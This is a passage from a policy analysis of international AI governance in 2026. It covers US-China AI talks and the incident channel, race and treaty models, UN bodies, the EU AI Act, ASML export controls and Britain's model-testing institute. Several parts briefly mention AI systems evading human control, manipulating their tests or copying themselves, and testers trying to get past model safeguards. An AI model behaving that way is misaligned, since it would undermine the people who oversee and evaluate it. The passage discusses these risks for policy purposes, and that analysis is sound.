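Both governments had promised that the dialogue would meet by the end of November, but it is not clear that it did. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for that month. Neither government seems to have announced a session since.

Officials may have met without publicity. Xinhua covered the September exchange in New York in a single sentence, so a short conversation in Shenzhen could easily have gone unreported. The governments might also count the leaders' discussion as the promised exchange. But a session that settled the rules for the incident channel would have been worth announcing, and the governments have published no such rules.

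Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December, for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they will probably have to decide there on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of imports from each side and on the future of their tariff truce. AI isn't on the reported agenda, but they could still use the meeting to start the incident channel or put Bessent's military understanding into a text that both governments publish.

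### What the promises cost

The table places each outcome on the ladder of agreements.

| Meeting | Outcome | Rung | Cost to the parties | Can each side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2023 | Agreement to hold AI talks | Dialogue | Officials' time | Yes |
| Geneva, May 2024 | One exchange of views | Dialogue | Officials' time | Yes |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Political commitment | Almost none | No |
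| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold AI talks | Dialogue | Officials' time | Yes |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue | Dialogue | Officials' time | Yes |
| Washington, September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Incident channel, not known to be working | Little until a government has to report a failure | Only if an unreported incident becomes known |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions, according to Bessent | Political commitment, if China confirms it | Almost none | No |

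Nothing on the list is binding or limits what either country may build. The Lima statement's promise on nuclear use ranks highest, but it was also one of the easiest to make, since neither leader wanted to leave that decision to a machine. Inspectors could check it only by examining nuclear command systems, which are among the last things either government would show a rival. By Andrew Kydd's test, the promise is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy state would have made it too.

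The incident channel ranks lower, but using it could eventually do a government more harm. Reporting a failure would embarrass one of the country's leading companies and might reveal what that company's systems can do. If Washington reported a contained accident that Beijing could not have discovered, the report would be much better evidence of trust than another statement about human control.

The record of talks is also thinner than the number of announcements suggests. The two governments have agreed three times in three years, in San Francisco, Beijing and Washington, to hold an AI dialogue. They are publicly known to have held only two sessions, one in Geneva and one added to the trade talks in New York. The second and third agreements mostly revived a dialogue that had lapsed after Geneva.

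It is encouraging that interest in talks has survived a change of president and party in Washington, and that the Shenzhen meeting went ahead in the week that the United States tightened its chip controls. However, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained open. Both governments seem to value a stable relationship enough to keep AI talks going despite other disputes. Although this falls short of trust, it is significant because China has broken off contacts over smaller disputes.

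### Unofficial dialogues

American and Chinese experts have kept meeting even when their governments were not talking. Diplomats call these meetings Track II, to distinguish them from official negotiations. The participants are often former officials or well-connected scholars, who can explore an idea without committing anyone to it.

The longest-running dialogue series on AI and security is between Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington. It has held 14 rounds since October 2019 and produced three reports on terminology. Shared definitions matter because the two governments can't agree on what to call AI. Xiao says that expert dialogues in recent years have covered loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks, and that many experts on both sides have similar worries.

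Another series of unofficial talks covers the digital economy. Its eighth round took place in Beijing in October 2025, with semiconductors on the agenda. The participants spoke off the record but published a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Scientists from China and the West have also held their own meetings. At one in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao called for red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

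It is hard to tell how much these meetings have influenced governments. Experts were discussing AI and nuclear weapons years before the Lima statement, but the two governments had their own reasons to make it. People who attend such meetings are also likely to be more worried about AI, or more eager for cooperation, than the officials who make decisions. The Tsinghua papers are not neutral. Xiao asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival but makes no comparable request of Beijing.

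Unofficial talks are probably most useful for technical groundwork. For example, experts could draft a list of reportable incidents and test it against past cases before the governments considered it. Sun recommends this approach for deciding which weapons beyond nuclear ones should stay under human control.

### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubts that binding agreements are possible for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he instead proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Most of the important decisions would be domestic, and talks between the governments would support them.

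First, the United States and China could share knowledge about AI safety. American researchers have more experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Chinese regulators have spent four years running a system that requires companies to register and test their models. Some exchanges would be risky, because a test for a dangerous ability can show how to build it. Sheehan suggests sharing methods that add far more safety than capability. A method that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

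Talks can also help by letting each side see what the other is doing. Governments with no information tend to assume that their rival is ignoring safety. Sheehan doesn't expect American officials to take Chinese assurances on trust, but thinks they can soon tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. This is plausible because expertise is hard to fake. But a government can understand a risk well and still decide to take it, so these conversations are better evidence of what a government understands than of how cautiously it will act.

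Sheehan also insists that the dialogue must not become a negotiation in which China offers more safety in return for looser chip controls. A government that adopted safety measures only as a concession would probably implement them badly. This objection is strong for research and testing, which depend on real effort, but weaker for a cap on training compute, because inspectors could measure compute whatever a government's motives. Officials may find it hard to keep safety and chip controls separate, since trade negotiators led the September talks.

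Parallel safety fits the current situation well. Both governments already restrict their own companies for domestic reasons, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November is close to what Sheehan proposed in July. Parallel safety also doesn't require China to accept American leadership or Trump to accept global rules.

It could make a later pause harder, however. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that races has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Suppose that shared safety methods cut this by a quarter, to 11.25%, without slowing anyone down. For equal rivals, the cost of lost control above which each would pause if the other did becomes

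1/0.1125 × 0.7769 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 2.45

compared with 1.59 before. Two countries that put the cost at 2 could have kept a joint pause under the old risk. With safer methods, each would race whatever the other did. The danger would fall from 15% to 11.25% if they were going to race anyway, but rise from zero to 11.25% if they would otherwise have paused. As no joint pause is in sight, sharing the methods looks like the better choice today.

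The main weakness of safety in parallel is that it covers only precautions that a country would take alone. It can't help if the necessary precaution is to give up a lead, because neither country would do that without assurance about what the other would do. Sheehan accepts that the approach might not be enough and that the governments would then have to adapt quickly.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, proposes a pact that doesn't rest on trust. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in compute use. If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop.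 Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit, and that the pact would need only to deter cheating, through detection and serious enough consequences, rather than make it impossible.

Most of these signs would be visible only inside the companies, so a rival could not observe them without the kind of access governments have refused in the past. A jump in compute is the main exception. The dialogue doesn't have to solve the access problem first. Officials already need to agree on which AI behaviour is alarming enough to report if the incident channel is to work, and the same list could later serve as Wagman's warning signs.

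## How many states an agreement needs

Most of the race models above have two players, and the closest thing to AI arms control in 2026 has been a conversation between two governments. Political scientists call a world with two dominant powers bipolar and one with several multipolar. Which of these a forecast assumes matters a great deal, because a deal that needs only Washington and Beijing is far easier to reach than one that needs 20 governments, or all 193 members of the United Nations.

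### Who could race

The bipolar assumption fits frontier AI well for now. The United States and China have most of the world's compute, and their companies make the strongest models. A state that can't train a frontier model can't win a race to superintelligence, so its promise not to try would add little to an agreement.

This may not last. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a state that now has a twentieth of the compute needed to train a dangerous model would have enough in under three years without buying more chips.

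Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when no team knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster between bitter enemies is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. With half as much enmity, the chance is zero with two teams, 33% with three and 60% with five. A team benefits from its caution only if it wins. More rivals make winning less likely, so each team gives up more caution to improve its chances.

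Adding teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capabilities vary ten times as widely, going from two bitter enemies to five cuts the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is usually so capable that it doesn't need to cut corners. The model also draws every team's capability from the same range, so the finding that more teams raise the risk applies to new rivals nearly as strong as the old ones. Britain or India joining the race today would change the risk much less.

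A larger group is also harder to trust. Suppose each state has a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others. A government can be 90% sure that one partner will comply, but only 66% sure that four all will and 39% sure that nine all will. A country that needed to be at least 63% sure that all the others would comply, as in one of the earlier examples, could accept four partners but not five. Leaving a capable state out of the agreement doesn't solve this problem, since that state can still race.

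### Why states stay outside

The economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would join a treaty that no court could enforce. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), a treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simple version of the theory, with invented numbers, has 20 identical states. A state that holds back loses 3.5 but makes each of the 20 states, including itself, better off by 1. A state that holds back alone therefore ends up 2.5 worse off, although each state would gain 20 − 3.5 = 16.5 if they all held back.

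The treaty that survives has four members. Each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, while the 16 outsiders get 4 each without holding back. If one member left, the other three would lose by continuing to hold back, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. That prospect keeps the four together, but it doesn't attract a fifth state, which would get 1.5 inside the treaty and gets 4 outside. The table shows what happens if states lose more by holding back.

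| Cost of holding back | Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Each would get if all 20 held back | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 16.5 | 20% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 50% |
| 15.5 | 16 | 0.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 80% |

Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can have many members only when there is little to gain from cooperating, because a larger potential gain makes states more tempted to let others do the work.

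Barrett had pollution in mind, where each country's emissions add to the total. The theory fits AI if each extra project adds a bit more danger. If a single reckless project could cause the whole catastrophe, nobody benefits until every capable state holds back. Each state would then get 16.5 if all 20 complied, and a state that broke the agreement would hurt itself too. Full membership could last in this 20-player trust game, but one government that doubted the danger would be enough to end it.

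Outsiders can also undo some of what members achieve. If members banned certain training runs, a country that still allowed them could attract the data centres, researchers and money. Chinese companies already rent American chips abroad, so a deal that applied only to American and Chinese territory would not cover their use of those chips.

Trade restrictions can reverse this logic. Suppose each member that stops trading with an outsider reduces the outsider's payoff by 0.5. With five members, the outsider gets 2.5 whether it joins or not. With six or more, every outsider does better by joining. This assumes that members lose nothing by restricting trade, which is optimistic. The treaty then needs only a way to reach six members, such as a rule that it takes effect once enough states have ratified it.

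The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals couldn't take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had joined, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In AI, the obvious penalty for staying out would be to withhold chips, because few countries could build frontier AI without American companies and their foreign suppliers. China is the exception because it is developing its own supply. If China stayed out, it could sell chips to the other outsiders, which would make the penalty much weaker.

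### Two powers, a coalition or everyone

An agreement between two powers has the fewest interests to reconcile and exposes the fewest secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty between themselves. But a third country is free to build what the two have given up. China, which was never a party, built a large force of the missiles that the treaty banned, and American officials cited this as one reason for leaving the treaty in 2019.

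A coalition can begin with the states that matter most and invite others later. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow. More than 100 states eventually joined. France and China refused and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, so the treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end it. The draft agreement to halt AI development similarly starts with a council of two members.

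Much depends on which states found the agreement. Dario Amodei's plan to pace frontier AI starts with democratic countries, which could agree on standards more easily. But China would then be the outsider in Barrett's model, gaining from their restraint while it caught up. China has too much compute for the democracies to ignore it for long.

Agreements open to everyone take more time. The Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed forum of 65 states, works by consensus, and Pakistan alone has blocked its negotiations on a ban on producing nuclear bomb material since 2009. Such agreements can still be strong. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 members and its own inspectors, and its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. The convention took more than a decade to negotiate and followed a 1990 deal in which the two superpowers agreed to destroy most of their own stocks.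 It has failed to stop some violations, such as Syria's use of chemical weapons after joining.

Small states would want something in return for joining, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many governments now want access to AI. Some would reject a pact that gave them only restrictions, whatever they thought of AI's risks, because it would look like an attempt by two powers to keep the technology for themselves.

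### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

All UN members have a say in the two main UN bodies on AI. Members approved the idea of both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement from September 2024. The General Assembly created them by consensus in August 2025 with resolution 79/325.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence but doesn't make rules. Its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and will publish an annual report, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. In the vote to appoint them, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN's record. The other 72 UN member states didn't vote. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The American delegate called the panel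 "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights, and describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may get it too late (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The panel has also begun to publish shorter briefs, including one on the Hugging Face attack.

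The UN AI panel's work could make an agreement more likely by persuading a government that it has underestimated the danger, since a panel with members from many countries is harder to dismiss as American or Chinese propaganda. However, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the panel needs political legitimacy as well as scientific independence. The panel has a serious legitimacy problem in Washington, where persuading the government would matter most.

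The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups, set up for open and inclusive discussion of matters such as safe AI and the gap between rich and poor countries (Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*). The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states.

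The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs found. Governments broadly agreed that AI has benefits and risks, that poor countries need more computing power and skills, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government can manage AI alone. None of these points limits what anyone may build. EJIL: Talk! finds that the statements included very little about where governments might deal with threats to peace or security. Access to AI was the topic most likely to produce commitments.

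The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder. The new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Even if the talks succeed, they will produce only a list of priorities to feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

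### What Washington objects to

The United States did not block the August 2025 resolution, but at a Security Council debate the next month it opposed all multilateral governance of AI (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). In February 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

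France convened another Council meeting on 23 September on the risk of losing control of AI, where Amodei and Sam Altman asked governments for safeguards. Kratsios answered that such worries were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

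China's support for UN oversight doesn't show that it wants limits. That support has required nothing of China so far, because no UN body has proposed a limit or asked to inspect a Chinese data centre. Washington's refusal of UN oversight also leaves room for some cooperation. In September 2025 Trump offered an AI-based system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention and said the UN could be constructive on individual projects (Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*). Two days after Kratsios spoke to the Security Council, the White House announced the incident channel with China. The administration's dislike of rules made by 193 states is compatible with a bilateral deal.

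### From Bletchley to Paris

A series of AI summits began outside the UN, with fewer countries and a narrower subject. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits.

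The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe. China took part but didn't sign. The most demanding text came from 16 companies, including one from China, Zhipu AI. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds, so it could decide how strict its promise was.

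The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. Its statement dealt mainly with access, jobs, energy use and the public interest. About 60 countries and organisations signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could paralyse AI development (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

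| Summit | Main subject | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Dangers of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, 2025 | Access, work, energy and the public interest | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed |

The number of signatories doubled while attention to catastrophic risk shrank. This is roughly what Barrett's theory predicts, since states give up little by signing vague texts. The changes of host and of American government also contributed. Britain, the country most committed to the original purpose, was one of the two that refused the broader text.

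The summits did have some useful results. Several countries set up institutes to test AI models, and Bletchley led to an international scientific report, chaired by Bengio, that was a forerunner of the UN panel's report.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi Jinping presented it as a response to calls from the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*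 (2026)).

The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. A photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows a Brazilian minister among the representatives of founding states at the ceremony. CCTV reported that Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and five others signed at the end of July.

By November WAICO had 38 founding members but was not yet operating. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, which its legislature did on 6 November. According to Xinhua, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China would now work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

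The agreement is a treaty, so it is more formal than the promises Xi and Trump have made each other. But it appears to commit members to an organisation, not to any restraint in building AI. Countries that join will probably hope for Chinese models, training and investment, and China gains an institution in which it is by far the strongest member. WAICO would be worthwhile if it helped poor countries use AI safely, but this would have little effect on a race between the United States and China.

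### Rival forums

The forums are now mainly a contest for influence. On 25 June the United States hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its coalition on chip and AI supply chains, and unveiled a declaration that governments should see AI "through the lens of opportunity" (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The UN held its Geneva dialogue on 6 July, and China held its signing ceremony on 15 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) treats these meetings as evidence of that divide.

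China has been gaining influence by showing up to international meetings. *国际会议时间变了* (2026), from the nationalist Chinese news site Guancha, relays a *Christian Science Monitor* report that the United States sent only an assistant-secretary-level official from the Commerce Department to Geneva. The Kenyan founder of an African legal group said that her online meetings used to be in the afternoon so that Americans could attend, but are now in the morning to suit the Chinese.

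But influence over meetings doesn't give either side control over AI, and neither could limit compute with only its own partners. Japan and South Korea, members of Pax Silica, supply essential chip technology. Indonesia and Brazil, founders of WAICO, are on the list of countries where Washington fears that advanced chips will be diverted. An agreement would need cooperation from both kinds of country.

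Rival groups can help with that. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had 22 parties, but they belonged to two alliances. Each alliance had a ceiling on its tanks and artillery and divided it among its own members, so the negotiators didn't have to settle 22 national limits together. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, each might bring in its partners in a similar way. WAICO would be much looser than a military alliance, and it may never be used to bring in partners. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes like-minded coalitions, the US-China deal on incidents and the UN's work as separate efforts that might eventually come together in the UN.

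How close an AI agreement comes to restraint is better measured by the share of the world's compute it would restrict than by its number of members. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The INF Treaty had two parties when it was signed, and both destroyed the missiles it banned. An AI limit that bound only the United States and China would cover about 82% of the compute added since 2022, while one that bound all 38 founders of WAICO would cover perhaps 10% to 15%. The Geneva dialogue did not restrict any compute, though the governments that took part have nearly all of the world's supply.

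If the two powers reached a deal, the UN Security Council could extend it to other countries. The Council can impose obligations on every member state, as it did in 2004 when it required them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It could similarly forbid states to host banned AI projects, which would spare the two powers from persuading each one to sign. Both powers have a veto, so neither could use the Council to force a limit on the other.

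## Europe's role

Britain and France also have vetoes in the Security Council, so the United States and China couldn't use the Council to extend a deal to other countries without European consent. Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since 1989, but Europe can also influence an agreement through its large market, a Dutch company that makes essential chipmaking machines, a treaty on AI and human rights, and people who know how to test AI models.

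Europe has little frontier AI. In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology." *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when her annual speech presented European AI as essential to independence.

### The AI Act and foreign developers

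The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

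The AI Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The draft treaty to halt AI development would ban training at a tenth of that level. Developers of these systemic-risk models must address dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They must also tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so officials may hear about a very large training run before it ends.

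These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). As a last resort, the Commission can keep a model off the European market.

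So far it seems to have used only the mildest of these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

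The EU has delayed other parts of the Act through an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, the powers that matter most for a US–China deal.

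Those powers also have gaps, because the Act exempts military systems, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company that kept its strongest model for its own research could argue that the Act didn't apply, even if the model was helping to build a more dangerous successor.

The AI Office is also short of people. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, Yicai reported. An open letter described by Uuk makes the related criticism that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare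 about themselves. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including those about compute.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU. A company that sells in Europe has to follow European rules there, and if making one version of its product is cheaper than making two, it will follow them everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because companies that already comply want their competitors to do the same. Bradford thinks this happens only when the market is large, the regulators are capable, the rules are strict, the customers can't move away and the product is hard to split into versions.

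Outside AI, EU rules have a mixed record of changing what companies do elsewhere. Apple gave iPhones a USB-C port worldwide in 2023 because the EU was about to require one. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers everywhere. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them beyond the law's reach.

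An example shows why either outcome is possible for frontier AI. Suppose a company makes a profit of 100 a year, 20 of it in Europe. The table gives invented costs for three kinds of rule.

| European rule | Cost of following it everywhere | Cost of a separate European version | Cost of leaving Europe | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 4 | 6 | 20 | Follow it everywhere |
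| Filters on what users can ask | 4 | 2 | 20 | Separate version |
| Low ceiling on training compute | 30 | Impossible | 20 | Leave |

An EU rule that requires testing should spread well beyond Europe, because a developer needs to test a model only once. A limit on training would also affect a model everywhere it is sold, but obeying it could make a company fall behind its competitors, which would hurt the company more than losing its European sales. The Brussels effect is therefore weakest for the type of rule that a treaty to slow AI would need.

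OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models in 2025 and apply their safety frameworks to models they sell worldwide. But they had already promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit a year earlier, so the Code may reflect the companies' existing practices more than it changed them. Meta refused to sign, and in 2024 it had withheld some models from the EU, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Other governments have borrowed some of the EU's ideas. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has special duties for "high-impact" systems, for example. But the EU has delayed its own rules for high-risk systems, which makes them less attractive to copy.

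The AI Act is harder to enforce against Chinese developers. It covers open-weight models that they offer in Europe, but the Commission can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a company with no European offices or revenue has little reason to fear a fine.

American pressure also weakens the effect. Washington objected to the draft Code of Practice in April 2025, and that August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) suggests that the new enforcement powers could make relations worse. European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay in July 2025, so the Omnibus cannot be blamed on Washington alone. The Commission began enforcing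 the frontier rules on schedule despite the threats, which is some evidence that American pressure has limits.

Europe's threat to bar a model from its market is also weaker if the US government might withhold the model anyway. The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026) describes the alarm in European capitals when the Trump administration abruptly ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its best models. European companies that depend on those models would suffer from a ban whichever government imposed it.

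### ASML and Washington

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on leading chips. It also dominates the market for the best older machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water (immersion). Nikon of Japan is the only other major supplier of these, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*. China has no EUV machines from ASML and makes its best AI chips with DUV machines.

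The Dutch government doesn't control this apparent leverage alone. American rules have kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). ASML also makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop production as well as sales.

The Dutch and US governments disagree about ASML's older machines. Under current Dutch rules, ASML needs a licence to ship its more advanced immersion machines to certain Chinese companies (van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban all immersion exports to China and restrict the servicing of machines already there. It would give allies 150 days to adopt similar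 controls (EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026)). After that, the United States could act alone.

The Dutch government called the reach of the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's exports, unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. In *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026), The Hague Insider expected a crucial vote in Congress soon.

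So far, the Netherlands has mostly used its influence to protect sales, and hasn't asked the United States or China for restraint in AI. That influence may weaken as China develops its own lithography machines.

### A treaty that exempts defence

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess the risks AI poses to all three, give people a remedy when AI violates their rights, and consider whether to ban some uses.

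The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves governments a lot of freedom. They have to address the risks from private companies, but they can either apply the convention's principles directly or take other measures. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely mainly on the AI Act. A party doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention doesn't cover national defence at all, so a state could comply fully while its military raced to build superintelligence.

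By October 2026 the Council of Europe's convention on AI had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, in May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if these conditions were met in December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027. American ratification is unlikely under an administration that rejects global governance of AI.

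Weak framework treaties sometimes lead to stronger ones. The Montreal Protocol grew out of a 1985 convention that didn't require countries to cut their use of any chemical. But an equivalent protocol for frontier AI would have to cover military work, which the Council of Europe's AI convention exempts, and would need to include China, which had no part in writing that convention.

### Testing models and checking limits

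Britain's main asset is the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and try to get round the models' safeguards. In late 2024 it published the results of tests it had run with its American counterpart on an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect. It has no legal right to examine a model, so it depends on companies to grant access. The EU has strong legal powers but few evaluators, and von der Leyen has said she wants to work with Britain and Canada on evaluation and verification.

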